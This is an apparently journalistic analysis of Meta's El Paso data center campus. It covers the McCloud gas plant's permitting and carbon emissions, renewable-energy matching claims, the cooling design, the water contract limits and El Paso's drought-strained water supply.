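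In discussing an earlier El Paso Electric project, the Texas Observer's *The Sunniest City in Texas is Expanding … Natural Gas Production* explained that a plant that gets its state permit before a nonattainment ruling is largely exempt from the tougher requirements. If the EPA designates the county as nonattainment after McCloud gets its permit, the plant could run for years under the older rules.

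### The state air permit and the 2026 pause

McCloud needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) in addition to the PUC's certificate. It is unclear whether TCEQ has issued one. Texas generally requires this permit before a company builds equipment that will pollute the air, so Enchanted Rock cannot install the engines with only the December certificate.

How much the public learns depends on the type of permit. In a full review, TCEQ examines the individual plant and residents can comment. Texas also has faster permits with the same terms for every site that qualifies. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reported in July that regulators were letting data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. If McCloud gets one of these faster permits, there may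 be no local study of its effect on ozone.

Governor Greg Abbott halted two kinds of approvals for data centers in 2026, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). In August, he ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid and paused approval of new connections until the audit was complete. On September 21, he told TCEQ to stop approving environmental permits for data center projects. TCEQ handles permits for stormwater at construction sites as well as for air pollution, so the second order affected much more than power plants.

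The August pause probably had no direct effect on McCloud. The audit fell mainly to ERCOT, which does not cover El Paso, and the plant will initially run disconnected from the grid. Neither order stopped the PUC case, and the judges made their recommendation in it two days after Abbott's letter to TCEQ.

The September pause lasted eight weeks and could have delayed the air permit if El Paso Electric's application was pending and TCEQ treated the plant as part of a data center project. Abbott's office told TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and TCEQ restarted its reviews on November 16, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). But El Paso Electric could not have built the plant before the PUC approved it on December 3, so the pause would have delayed construction only if the air permit was still unfinished by then.

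In October, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still going through despite the pause. TCEQ said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications.

Another pause is possible after Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, takes office in January 2027. She promised during her campaign to keep data center approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws. A permit TCEQ has already issued would be much safer from such an order than one still under review. ERCOT plans to report its findings on community impacts to the PUC on December 10, more than three weeks after TCEQ resumed issuing permits. Public Citizen criticized TCEQ for going ahead before residents could see the findings.

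### How much carbon dioxide the plant would emit

Catalysts do not remove carbon dioxide, so these emissions depend almost entirely on how much gas the engines burn. Burning gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. A megawatt-hour of electricity is equal to 3.412 million Btu, but an engine needs more fuel than that because it loses most of the heat. At an assumed efficiency of 35%, each megawatt-hour would produce:

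3.412 ÷ 0.35 × 117 = about 1,140 pounds

The plant's yearly emissions at full output would then be:

366 MW × 8,760 hours = 3.2 million megawatt-hours

3.2 million × 1,140 ÷ 2,000 = about 1.8 million tons

McCloud could not run at full output all year while disconnected from the grid, because it has to keep engines in reserve. At the expected average of 198 megawatts, it would emit about 1 million tons a year. The next table shows how this estimate changes with engine efficiency, which is uncertain for engines this small.

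| Assumed efficiency | At the expected load | At full output all year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 million tons | 2.1 million tons |
| 35% | 1.0 million tons | 1.8 million tons |
| 40% | 0.9 million tons | 1.6 million tons |

An average American car emits about five tons a year, so a million tons equals the emissions of about 200,000 cars. In their investigation, El Paso Matters and ProPublica estimated that the region's three big data center projects would together match the emissions of more than two million cars. The other two projects are the OpenAI and Oracle campus in New Mexico, known as Project Jupiter, and the proposed center at Fort Bliss. McCloud would account for roughly a tenth of that total at its expected load. These estimates leave out methane, a more powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines before the fuel reaches the engines.

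Some of the plant's opponents expect far higher emissions. El Chuqueño's *People Rising* quotes Matt Rodriguez, co-founder of the local group Amanecer People's Project, who said the plant would emit more than all three of El Paso's existing gas plants and "double the pollution". That looks too high for carbon dioxide. If El Paso Electric supplies about 10 million megawatt-hours a year from its existing plants and purchases, as estimated earlier, and 58% comes from fossil fuels, it already supplies about 5.8 million megawatt-hours of fossil power. McCloud would add 1.7 million at the expected load. Even at full output, its engines would have to emit almost twice as much per megawatt-hour as the existing fossil supply to double the total. Rodriguez could be right about a particular local pollutant only if McCloud's pollution controls were poor.

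Emissions could fall after the bridge period. If El Paso Electric connects McCloud to the grid, it could run more efficient plants first and use the engines only when demand is high. But if the campus grows, the engines could still run often. The fuel use that the utility reports to federal agencies each year will show which happens.

### What matching does and does not change

When Meta broke ground in October 2025, it said the campus's electricity use would be "matched with 100% clean and renewable energy". In ordinary annual matching, a company pays for at least as much renewable generation as a site uses in a year. That generation can happen at other hours and in other places, so the campus itself does not have to run on it. Companies usually keep count with renewable energy certificates, each of which represents one megawatt-hour and can be claimed only once.

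Region 2 shows how far an annual match can be from a supply of renewable power. On an average day it would use about 4,750 megawatt-hours. A solar farm of 660 megawatts would produce the same amount, but over perhaps 10 hours of daylight:

| | 10 hours of sun | 14 hours of night | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 2's use | 1,980 MWh | 2,770 MWh | 4,750 MWh |
| Solar output | 4,750 MWh | 0 | 4,750 MWh |
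| Use matched in the same hours | 1,980 MWh | 0 | 1,980 MWh |

The annual match would be 100%, but the hourly match, which counts only renewable power produced in the same hour it is used, would be 42%. Reaching a 100% hourly match would require batteries or other sources that also produce power at night, such as wind, and would cost more. Meta has not promised an hourly match for El Paso.

Meta's special rate from El Paso Electric includes a renewable option that works in 15-minute intervals, so surplus solar at noon would not offset gas power at midnight. If Meta chose this option for a large part of its load, its renewable energy claim about the campus would be considerably stronger.

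Argus Media reported that Meta plans to pay for renewable projects "elsewhere", without saying where. Projects on the ERCOT grid can reduce fossil fuel use there, which helps the climate as much as an equal cut in El Paso would. The size of the benefit depends on what the new power replaces. If 1.7 million megawatt-hours of solar replaced electricity from efficient gas plants that emit 800 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would avoid about 700,000 tons, compared with McCloud's million. Replacing coal power would avoid more than McCloud emits, while adding solar at hours when Texas already has too much would avoid very little.

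Unlike carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides cause harm that depends on where people breathe them. A solar farm near Dallas may clean up the air near a gas plant there, but McCloud's engines would still have to produce every megawatt-hour that Region 2 uses, so their exhaust in El Paso would not change.

Solar power in El Paso that fed into the main grid would not reduce McCloud's exhaust during the bridge period either, because the plant has no connection to that grid. It could still benefit the city by cutting pollution from other El Paso Electric plants, such as Newman. McCloud's engines would run less only if Meta wired panels directly to Region 2 or the campus used less power.

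Meta needs a large but attainable amount of renewable energy. Matching the campus's annual electricity use would take about 3,000 megawatts of solar with typical desert output, assuming a one-gigawatt campus with a 90% load factor. In March 2026 Meta said it had contracts for projects that were adding more than 5,000 megawatts of clean energy in Texas. That total would be more than enough for the El Paso campus, but it covers the whole state, where Meta has two other data centers, and the company did not specify how much is for El Paso.

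A convincing account of the match would list the projects, the grid each one serves, the year each started and the certificates Meta used for the campus. It should also show whether Meta's contracts made new projects possible, because buying certificates from a solar farm that would operate anyway does little to cut emissions. According to Inside Climate News, neither Meta nor El Paso Electric answered questions about how the matching would work.

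### The earlier statements about solar power

Many people in El Paso expected the campus to use renewable power. El Paso Electric had said that existing infrastructure would support the campus and that Meta was looking to use a new solar farm. Its representatives continued to point to solar or other renewable power in 2024 and 2025, until the gas plant application that December. Verónica Carbajal of the Sembrando Esperanza Coalition, an El Paso economic and environmental justice group, said residents had heard that Meta was "going green". She said her group "realized that was an illusion" when it read the contracts.

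The city's December 2023 incentive agreement with Wurldwide described the company as exploring alternative energy, including solar, but stated that it "shall not be obligated to pursue" such sources. The city therefore had no binding promise of solar power when it approved the tax breaks, and Wurldwide did not break the agreement by turning to gas.

The complaint still has some basis. El Paso Electric's statements in 2024 and 2025 were about how the campus would get its power, while Meta's October 2025 pledge was about matching its electricity use with renewable energy. Someone who heard both could easily take them for the same promise. Council member Chris Canales, who voted for the incentives, said Meta had publicly committed to renewable power, including solar panels on the site, and should keep that commitment. He told Perez that he could understand using gas to meet an immediate need,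 and that the change was "not a huge thing" but still concerned him.

El Paso Electric says it chose a gas plant because of speed and the shortage of land for solar beside the campus. On renewable energy, its spokesperson, Jacob Reyes, pointed to Meta's matching pledge. Meta has said it continues to work with El Paso Electric and energy developers to add new power to the grid. These explanations are compatible with each other. Speed may justify using gas for the bridge period, but it does not explain why nobody corrected the expectation of solar power before the application became public.

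### Effects on the utility's and the city's climate goals

El Paso Electric has committed to 80% carbon-free energy by 2035 and 100% by 2045. In 2024, 41.7% of its energy was carbon-free, with 37 percentage points from nuclear power and 4.7 from solar. Inside Climate News asked the utility how it would meet the targets while adding gas plants. Its spokesperson did not answer the question but said the utility was continuing to expand renewable generation while responding to rapid growth in demand.

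The campus makes the targets harder to reach even if gas supplies only part of its electricity, because the percentages apply to a bigger total. The table holds existing customers' use constant at an estimated 10 million megawatt-hours and adds all of the campus's use, including electricity from McCloud.

| Campus size | Total supply | Share that 2024's carbon-free power would cover | New carbon-free power needed for 80% |
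|---|---|---|---|
| No campus | 10.0 million MWh | 42% | 3.8 million MWh |
| 440 MW | 13.5 million MWh | 31% | 6.6 million MWh |
| 1,000 MW | 17.9 million MWh | 23% | 10.1 million MWh |

The Copperhead and Black Mountain solar farms would together supply about 0.8 million megawatt-hours. With the full campus, El Paso Electric would need more than 12 times that much by 2035.

El Paso Electric could report a higher carbon-free percentage by leaving McCloud out of its total, on the grounds that the plant serves a single customer, or by counting renewable power that Meta buys elsewhere. Neither choice would change the plant's emissions. Readers of future sustainability reports should check whether the total includes McCloud and whether the carbon-free share comes from power that the utility delivers.

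The 2045 target may also conflict with the plant's working life. If the utility spreads McCloud's cost over 20 years from 2027, it will still be recovering that cost in 2046. To meet the target, it could close the plant early, keep it only as an idle reserve, or switch to a carbon-free fuel if the engines could use one. Doubts about the goal predate Meta's gas plant. In *El Paso Electric planning to add new natural gas power plants*, Mendoza-Moyers (2023) reported that the utility intended to add four more gas units by 2040, and that researchers at the Rocky Mountain Institute, which advocates carbon-free energy, thought this would make a fully carbon-free supply difficult even by 2050.

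The city's own plan, submitted to the EPA in December 2025, aims to halve emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. El Paso Electric applied to build McCloud that same month. City officials had not foreseen the plant, so the plan leaves it out, and Canales said the plant would run contrary to the city's goals. It would add a million tons of emissions a year from 2027, three years before the 2030 deadline. Offsetting that would mean taking about 200,000 cars off the road in a city of about 700,000 people.

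Renewable certificates from another region would not remove those tons from a count of what El Paso's own power plants emit. Meta could report the campus as fully matched with renewable energy while the city reports rising emissions, and both could be correct because they follow different accounting rules. To show progress toward 2030, the city would have to explain which method it uses.

By May 2026 the city had begun to treat data center rules as part of its climate plan. The City of El Paso's *Draft Data Center Policy Framework* proposes a common set of rules to replace project-by-project decisions. Such rules could require future developers to disclose their power sources before the city grants incentives. The city cannot add a solar requirement to its existing agreement with Meta without the company's consent.

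## Cooling the servers and the water it takes

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store no energy, so a server that draws 1,000 watts gives off 1,000 watts of heat. At full size, the El Paso campus will have to get rid of about one gigawatt of heat, equal to the output of 670,000 household space heaters.

Liquid coolant takes heat from the chips because it carries far more heat than the same volume of air. It flows past the chips, warms up and travels through sealed pipes to equipment outdoors, where it loses its heat before it returns. Meta calls these pipes a "closed loop" in its descriptions of the campus. A data center with a closed loop can still use a lot of water, depending on how the outdoor equipment passes the heat to the air.

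### Evaporative, dry and hybrid cooling

In an evaporative system, warm water trickles through moving air. Some of it evaporates, which takes heat out of the rest. This works especially well in a desert. When the air is 100°F with 15% humidity, evaporation can cool water to almost 67°F.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over pipes of coolant, and no water evaporates. But the coolant can never get colder than the air, and it loses heat more slowly as the two temperatures get closer. If the coolant arrives at 120°F, it is 50 degrees warmer than the air on a 70°F morning but only 20 degrees warmer on a 100°F afternoon. With the same airflow, the cooler then removes about 40% as much heat as in the morning.

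The operator can make up for this by running the fans faster, but a fan turning 20% faster uses about 73% more power. Extra dry coolers also help, but they require more land and equipment. If the coolant is still too warm, the operator needs chillers, which work like air conditioners and use much more electricity than fans. The extra cooling is needed on hot afternoons, when El Paso Electric has the least spare power and Meta's special rate is highest.

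A hybrid system uses only dry coolers in mild weather and also evaporates water in hot weather. It may spray water into the air before the air reaches the dry coolers, or send some of the heat to a separate evaporative unit.

| Method | Water evaporated per megawatt-hour of heat | Electricity for cooling | Performance on a 100°F afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | About 390 gallons | Lowest | Good in dry air |
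| Dry | None | Highest on hot days | Weaker, and may need chillers |
| Hybrid | None in mild weather, up to 390 gallons in the heat | In between | Good while water is available |

*An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater* gives energy efficiency as the usual reason for cooling with water. Colorado Springs Utilities, which also has to plan for large data centers, tells its customers that dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity.

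### What Meta has disclosed about the design

Meta (2026) told the El Paso City Council in a June letter that the cooling system would need no water in most months and would use it only in the hottest weather, a design that amounts to a hybrid system. El Paso Water's *EPWater Discusses Water Service to Meta* adds that the company changed its design to meet the utility's terms.

The El Paso campus will use a closed cooling loop, like the data centers Meta now calls typical, but evaporation will help cool it. Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025) describes the typical design as a closed loop with dry coolers that uses no water for cooling during operation. Meta expects its data center in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, which has this design, to use less water in a year than two full-service restaurants. Statements about Meta's typical data center therefore don't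 apply to El Paso.

Meta has not disclosed the temperature at which the campus will start using water, which equipment will evaporate it, or how much extra electricity the cooling will need on a hot day. Meta reported a power usage effectiveness of 1.08 across all its data centers for 2024. This measure divides a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt campus would use about 74 megawatts for cooling and other overhead, but a site that relies on dry cooling in the desert could need more.

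It is also unclear whether Meta's water contract requires a closed loop or only limits the volume of water. In May 2026, Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, urged the utility's board to make closed-loop cooling a contractual requirement for all AI data centers. Meta's water conservation plan, which a city ordinance requires, might resolve some of these questions, but El Paso Water had not received it as of July.

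### The limits in the water contract

El Paso Water's December 2023 contract with Meta limits both average and single-day water use, and the limits rise in three tiers as the campus grows. The table gives the figures from the City of El Paso's *Data Centers* page, with the averages converted to yearly volumes. For its household comparison, the city assumes that each home uses 202 gallons a day.

| Tier | Average per day | Maximum in one day | Average over a year | Homes using as much as the average |
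|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100,000 gallons | 300,000 gallons | 37 million gallons | 500 |
| II | 750,000 gallons | 1 million gallons | 274 million gallons | 3,700 |
| III (full build-out) | 1.5 million gallons | 2.5 million gallons | 548 million gallons | 7,400 |

Texas Standard's account of the water agreement also gave the averages of 750,000 and 1.5 million gallons a day. At the top tier, the campus could use about a third more water than the Marathon refinery, which bought an average of 1.1 million gallons a day in 2024.

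Public discussion often confuses the two limits. For example, KWBU's *El Paso Residents Voice Concerns Over Rapid Rise of Data Centers* (2026) compared the campus's water use with that of 12,375 homes. The comparison is correct for a day at the 2.5-million-gallon maximum, but the campus may not average that much over a year.

El Paso Water says that adding phases does not raise the limits and that the size of the meter and pipes will restrict how much the campus can take in a day. This is a strong safeguard for the daily maximum but a weaker one for the average, because pipes that can deliver 2.5 million gallons on one day can do so every day, or 913 million gallons a year. Holding Meta to the lower average depends on the utility checking its meter readings and on what the contract lets it do if Meta exceeds that average. The public accounts do not include details of either, or of the period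 over which the utility calculates the average.

### How much Meta expects to use

Brad Davis, Meta's director of data center community and economic development, said in October 2025 that he assumed consumption would be "far less" than the contract allows. El Paso Water has since published a figure from an independent consultant, who estimated an average of 480,000 gallons a day over the year:

480,000 × 365 = about 175 million gallons a year

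That is as much as 2,400 homes use, and just under a third of the average limit. The utility's chief executive, John Balliew, told the city council in July that Meta would reach the daily maximum only if the temperature hit 117°F, which El Paso has never recorded (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso Water reassures public on Meta data center's water usage*).

Meta has compared the campus's water use to that of golf courses, but its comparisons differ. In its June letter, it projected less water than two typical courses in the Southwest use, while a spokesperson told KTEP, El Paso's public radio station, that use would be "similar to a typical golf course in west Texas". Oracle's *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026) puts a desert course at 120 million to more than 200 million gallons a year. By that measure, the consultant's estimate is consistent with one course, while two courses would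 use at least 240 million gallons a year.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how often the campus will need water. At the daily maximum, it would take 70 days to use 175 million gallons. Balliew expects the campus to stay below that maximum, so the use would be spread over more days, averaging about 1.5 million gallons a day if it took 120 days. If nearly all the water is for cooling, the hot weather Meta has in mind probably covers a large part of the summer.

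The consultant took El Paso's climate into account, but it is unclear whether the estimate used past weather or a forecast for the hotter summers ahead, or whether it assumed the full gigawatt. Either assumption could change the estimate a lot.

### How far the water would go

The contract would not let Meta cool the whole campus by evaporation. One gigawatt of heat adds up to 86.4 trillion joules in a day, and evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 million joules:

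86.4 trillion ÷ 2.45 million = 35.3 million kilograms, or about 9.3 million gallons

The average limit of 1.5 million gallons is about a sixth of that, and the daily maximum is a little over a quarter. The expected 480,000 gallons would remove about 5% of the campus's heat over a year, so dry cooling would have to remove the rest.

In practice the water would remove slightly less heat than this, because some of it is drained before it evaporates. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators regularly flush out the salty water and replace it. Meta's data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico, reuses cooling water many times before discharging it. El Paso Water says the El Paso campus will also produce industrial wastewater and will need a permit to send it to the city's sewers.

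Meta could avoid evaporation by using more electricity. Evaporating 1,000 gallons removes about 2.6 megawatt-hours of heat. A chiller that moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity would need about 0.65 megawatt-hours of electricity to remove that much heat. Replacing all 175 million gallons would take about 113,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 1.4% of the full campus's electricity.

That is a small share of the total, but nearly all of it would come in hot weather. On a day when the campus would otherwise evaporate 1.5 million gallons of water, chillers running for the 10 hottest hours would need almost 100 megawatts, about a quarter of the McCloud plant's full output. The campus is already short of power, so water may be easier to get.

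Project Jupiter, the OpenAI and Oracle campus just across the state line, is planned to operate in the same climate without evaporative cooling. Oracle says day-to-day cooling there needs no added water. The developers expected the campus to use an average of 20,000 gallons a day, 4% of the estimate for Meta's. Project Jupiter will generate its own electricity, so its cooling will not add to demand on El Paso Electric's system on hot afternoons.

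### Water use at other Meta data centers

Measurements from Meta's existing sites are a useful check on the El Paso estimate. The first three rows of the table cover established data centers in the western half of the country, each using about 1.1 million megawatt-hours a year. The data are for 2024 and come from Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025), with water use converted from megaliters. The last column scales each site's water use up to the 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year that the El Paso campus would use at one gigawatt and a 90% load factor.

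| Site | Water withdrawn per year | Gallons per megawatt-hour | Daily average at El Paso's full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Lunas, New Mexico | 67 million gallons | 58 | 1.3 million gallons |
| Fort Worth, Texas | 82 million gallons | 74 | 1.6 million gallons |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | 35 million gallons | 31 | 680,000 gallons |
| El Paso, expected | 175 million gallons | 22 | 480,000 gallons |
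| El Paso, average limit | 548 million gallons | 69 | 1.5 million gallons |

If the El Paso campus used as much water per megawatt-hour as Los Lunas, it would come close to the average limit, and at Fort Worth's rate it would exceed it. To meet the consultant's estimate, the campus has to use about 60% less than Los Lunas. That is plausible because those sites are older and Meta designed El Paso to consume no water for cooling during most of the year, but the estimate depends on the new design working as planned.

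A state agency's figure for water use at Los Lunas supports Meta's. *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation by the general counsel of New Mexico's water rights office, puts the site's average use at 213.4 acre-feet a year, or about 70 million gallons, mainly for cooling. But use can change quickly. Water withdrawals at Los Lunas rose 76% between 2022 and 2023, while electricity use rose only 19%. A single year of use near 480,000 gallons a day at El Paso would not show that the campus will stay near that level.

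Meta's AI campus in northeast Louisiana is closer in purpose to the El Paso campus, but only forecasts of its water use are available so far. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee cited an expected average of 1.5 million gallons a day, the same as El Paso's limit. Richland Today's *How much water will data center use?* compared Meta's estimate with the daily use of about 17,000 residents.

### Construction water and the first fill

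Building the campus also takes water, for jobs such as controlling dust. Meta says it has arranged with El Paso Water to use treated wastewater for construction work that doesn't need drinking water, but it has not published the volume. El Paso Water says construction use counts toward the 2.5-million-gallon daily maximum.

The contract's average limits are for drinking water, so the recycled supply for construction is not evidence that the campus will use recycled water for cooling. Lopez reported that Governor Greg Abbott, in his guidelines, asks data centers to reuse their own water. A closed loop reuses its coolant, but the campus cannot reuse water that evaporates outdoors.

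Meta will also have to fill the cooling loop before it can start the servers. It has not disclosed how much liquid this will take, but Project Jupiter offers a rough comparison. Oracle expects to use about 2.5 million gallons for each of four buildings there, spread over two to three years, and then no more than about 1,000 gallons a year to top up the system. Even if Meta needed four times Project Jupiter's total, or 40 million gallons, the first fill would equal less than three months of the campus's expected water use, and summer evaporation will use far more over the life of the campus.

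### What Meta's annual report would show

El Paso Water cannot publish Meta's meter readings, because Texas law bars water utilities from disclosing an individual customer's use. In *Data centers use lots of water and power*, Hunt and McAfee (2026) reported in August that Texas officials did not know exactly how much water the state's data centers use. Escobar asked for real-time reporting to the community, but Meta has promised only annual figures.

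Meta publishes its site data the year after it collects them. If the campus opens in 2028, its first figure should appear in 2029. Readers should look for "water withdrawal", which Meta's *Our approach to water restoration* defines as all the water taken from a source. "Consumption" excludes water that returns to the source, and the 2025 index gives it only as a total for all data centers. The index reports withdrawals in megaliters, or millions of liters:

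- About 660 megaliters would match the consultant's estimate.
- About 2,070 megaliters would equal the average limit at full build-out.

The result also has to be compared with electricity use, because a half-empty campus could easily stay under 660 megaliters. The expected rate is about 22 gallons per megawatt-hour, but it may be unusually high in the first year. Meta's data center in Mesa, Arizona, withdrew more than 600 gallons per megawatt-hour in 2024, when it used very little electricity.

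A yearly total cannot show whether Meta stayed under the daily maximum or how many days the campus ran without water. It may also omit construction water. Meta excluded 1,019 megaliters (about 269 million gallons) of construction water from its 2024 withdrawal figures.

The sale of 80% of the campus to BlackRock's funds may create another gap in Meta's reporting. In its index, Meta guarantees separate figures only for data centers it owns and combines leased ones into a single total. It will now lease the El Paso campus. In a June letter, a month before the deal, Meta promised withdrawal figures for each operational data center. In August it again promised detailed information about its water use. To keep that promise in El Paso, Meta would have to list the campus separately despite being a tenant.

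## Where El Paso's water comes from and Meta's pledge to replace what it uses

El Paso Water supplied an average of 108 million gallons a day in 2025, according to its *Annual Comprehensive Financial Report* (2026). Meta's campus would add only a small percentage to that, even if it used the maximum its contract allows. But the Rio Grande, one of the utility's main sources, is running low, and new supplies are expensive.

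### The city's sources

El Paso gets most of its water from wells. The largest source is the Hueco Bolson, an aquifer (water-bearing sand and gravel) east of the Franklin Mountains and beneath the campus. The city shares it with Fort Bliss and with Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican city of about 1.6 million people. The aquifer holds much more salty water than fresh, and heavy pumping can draw the salty water toward the freshwater wells.

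| Source | Where the water comes from | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hueco Bolson | Wells east of the Franklin Mountains | The city's largest source |
| Mesilla Bolson | Wells west of the mountains, in an aquifer that extends into New Mexico | Smaller than the Hueco supply |
| Rio Grande | A reservoir in New Mexico that releases water during the irrigation season | Two plants can treat about 100 million gallons a day |
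| Kay Bailey Hutchison Desalination Plant | Salty groundwater from the Hueco Bolson | Up to 27.5 million gallons a day |
| Reclaimed water | Treated wastewater, used for irrigation, industry and refilling the aquifer | The city collects about 57 million gallons of wastewater a day |

The plant figures are capacities, and how much each source provides depends largely on the river. The utility can rest some of its wells when the Rio Grande is full but has to pump more groundwater in a drought.

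### The drought and the new supplies

On July 6, 2026, the utility's chief executive, John Balliew, told the city council that the campus would have a "tiny tiny impact" on the water supply, as Gallegos reported. Two days later, the utility's board adopted a drought resolution. The Public Service Board's *Minutes* (2026) for July 8 include a forecast that the reservoir would end the irrigation season at 1.5% of its capacity. The utility expects its share of river water in 2027 to be limited, comparable to 2013, and delivered over a much shorter season.

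El Paso Water will have to pump more groundwater to get through the summer. The board allowed it to skip competitive bidding for drought projects, such as drilling wells and increasing the desalination plant's output, so it could finish them before demand peaks in 2027.

Meta did not cause this shortage, and its campus is not due to open until 2028. The campus will need most of its water on the hottest summer days. If the drought continues, the river will provide little water in summer, so the extra water will probably come from wells.

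The largest new supply under construction is the Pure Water Center, which will turn treated wastewater into as much as 10 million gallons of drinking water a day. El Paso Water expects to finish it in 2029 at a total cost of about $331 million. The center will be the first in the United States to send purified wastewater straight into a city's drinking water pipes.

The center would produce about 20 times as much as the campus expects to use. Its cost also gives an idea of what new water is worth in El Paso:

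$331 million ÷ 10 million gallons a day = about $33 million for each million gallons a day

At that price, new capacity would cost about $16 million to cover the campus's expected average of 480,000 gallons a day, or about $50 million to cover its average limit of 1.5 million gallons a day.

The utility is also expanding the desalination plant and drilling wells. El Paso Water's *PSB approves FY2026-27 budget, rates and fees* (2026) puts this year's spending on new supply, including the Pure Water Center, at $118 million. In the longer term, the utility plans to import groundwater and store water in aquifers.

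Residents already pay for such projects. The same budget raised the typical household's monthly bill by $9.99, or 12%, starting in March 2026. Very little of that increase can be due to Meta, because the utility is spending far more on replacing old pipes and expanding wastewater plants than on new supply.

### The campus's share of demand

The table compares the campus's water use with the city's demand on an average day and on the busiest day of 2025, June 18.

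| Campus use per day | City demand | Campus use as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 gallons, the expected average | 108.0 million gallons, average day | 0.4% |
| 1.5 million gallons, the average limit | 108.0 million gallons, average day | 1.4% |
| 1.5 million gallons, a rough estimate for a hot day | 154.8 million gallons, peak day | 1.0% |
| 2.5 million gallons, the daily maximum | 154.8 million gallons, peak day | 1.6% |

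The first row agrees with the utility's description of the campus as less than half a percent of demand. The city's pipes and pumps have also handled more water before. On the busiest day of 2020, the city used 170.7 million gallons, 15.9 million more than on the busiest day of 2025. That difference is over six times the campus's daily maximum. The utility could still have more trouble finding the water in a summer when the river supplies little.

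Leaks are a bigger problem for El Paso's water supply than the campus. El Paso Water pumped 39.8 billion gallons in 2025 but billed customers for only 32.6 billion. The difference includes unbilled uses and water that faulty meters missed, as well as leaks, so not all of it is waste. Still, fixing enough leaks to save 1% of the water pumped would free about 400 million gallons a year, more than twice what the campus is expected to use.

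Balliew mainly compared the campus's water use with that of the development planners once expected in the Northeast. A 2006 master plan assumed that housing there would use 2.3 million gallons a day, or 3.7 million if it was denser and included businesses. He said nobody would complain about the same amount of water going to homes or a golf course.

The comparison with homes leaves out the water that homes send to the sewer, which the utility can treat and reuse. El Paso's wastewater flow is a little over half of its water demand. At that rate, the planned homes would have used up about 1.1 million of the 2.3 million gallons. Almost all of the campus's cooling water will evaporate. At its expected average, the campus would still use up less than half as much water as the homes, but at its average limit it would use up more.

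Council member Josh Acevedo said he was still concerned because current demand might not reflect major changes in the climate. He mainly criticized Meta, which he said could change the size of its project with "almost zero oversight by the city". The fixed limits in the water contract address part of his criticism, but not his point about the climate, because 2.5 million gallons would be a larger share of a smaller supply.

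In her May letter to the utility's board, Escobar raised the issue of fairness. Residents have lived with mandatory restrictions since 1991, and many have replaced their lawns with desert plants. El Paso Water's *Budget and Rate Workshop for FY2026-27* (2025) shows the resulting drop in average use, from 225 gallons per person per day in 1976 to 126 in 2023. The goal for 2040 is 118 gallons.

Reaching that goal would save about 5.6 million gallons a day in a city of 700,000 people. The campus would cancel out about 9% of those savings at its expected use, and 27% if it used as much water as its average limit allows.

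Escobar was also worried about several data centers arriving at once. The one proposed at Fort Bliss would depend on the Hueco Bolson even if it used the base's own wells, The Texas Tribune reported. The Army has promised that the data center will be "water neutral" but has not explained how. In its request for developers, the Army rated El Paso's water risk as "extremely high".

### What the service agreement requires

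Meta's contract is for drinking water, and its public plans do not include cooling with treated wastewater. Switching to treated wastewater would spare the drinking water system, but El Paso already uses some of it to refill the Hueco Bolson aquifer. Any of this water that evaporated at the campus could not return to the aquifer.

Texas law requires El Paso Water to serve customers in its territory if it has the infrastructure and capability. The utility says it has both, because it planned Northeast El Paso's tanks, pumps and pipelines for growth and built many of them before Meta arrived. Developers' fees helped pay for them, but the utility says the money came "not solely" from existing ratepayers, which means ratepayers also paid part of it.

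Meta says its agreements ensure that it pays the full cost of its service, but it is unclear how much the company paid toward existing capacity. The campus will also use some of the utility's remaining capacity for other growth. The Public Service Board's *Minutes* (2026) for August 12 describe six more Northeast projects, including a storage tank, a pump station and new water mains. The board did not link them to Meta, but demand from the campus could make the area need such projects sooner.

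**Price.** Meta will pay the standard rate for very large users. The utility's average price is $0.007 per gallon for all customers. If Meta paid that average, its yearly bill would be:

- 175 million gallons (expected use) × $0.007 = about $1.2 million
- 548 million gallons (average limit) × $0.007 = about $3.8 million

At this price, Meta has little reason to use less water. Cooling with chillers instead of the expected 175 million gallons of water would take about 113,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. At the average price for the first phase of the campus, that electricity would cost $3.3 million before fuel. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the chillers would run on hot afternoons, when power is expensive.

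A price per gallon also suits the campus badly because the campus's demand is so uneven. El Paso Water must be ready to deliver 2.5 million gallons to the campus on any day, more than five times its expected average. The city's busiest day is only 1.4 times its average. El Paso Electric handles the same problem with its demand charge.

Escobar similarly asked the board for a separate data center rate that charges for peak capacity and requires money up front. The utility replied that it treats all customers consistently, as the law requires for customers in similar situations. That is a better reason to deny Meta a discount than to reject a charge for peak capacity, because the utility could apply the same charge to every large customer with uneven demand.

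Meta has to follow the same drought restrictions, conservation requirements and emergency measures as everyone else. Escobar asked the board to go further and put residents and existing businesses ahead of data centers during a drought.

The difference would matter most in a severe shortage. A ban on watering lawns would barely affect a data center. An equal percentage cut for all customers would force Meta to use more electricity for cooling or do less computing, while households would have to use less water. On July 8 the board added data centers to its definition of industrial customers, which could make it easier to write separate rules for them later.

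### Water used to generate the electricity

Power plants can use more water than the data centers they supply. Many gas plants boil water to drive a steam turbine and then evaporate more water to cool the steam. A modern combined-cycle plant cooled this way evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, and an older steam plant about 800.

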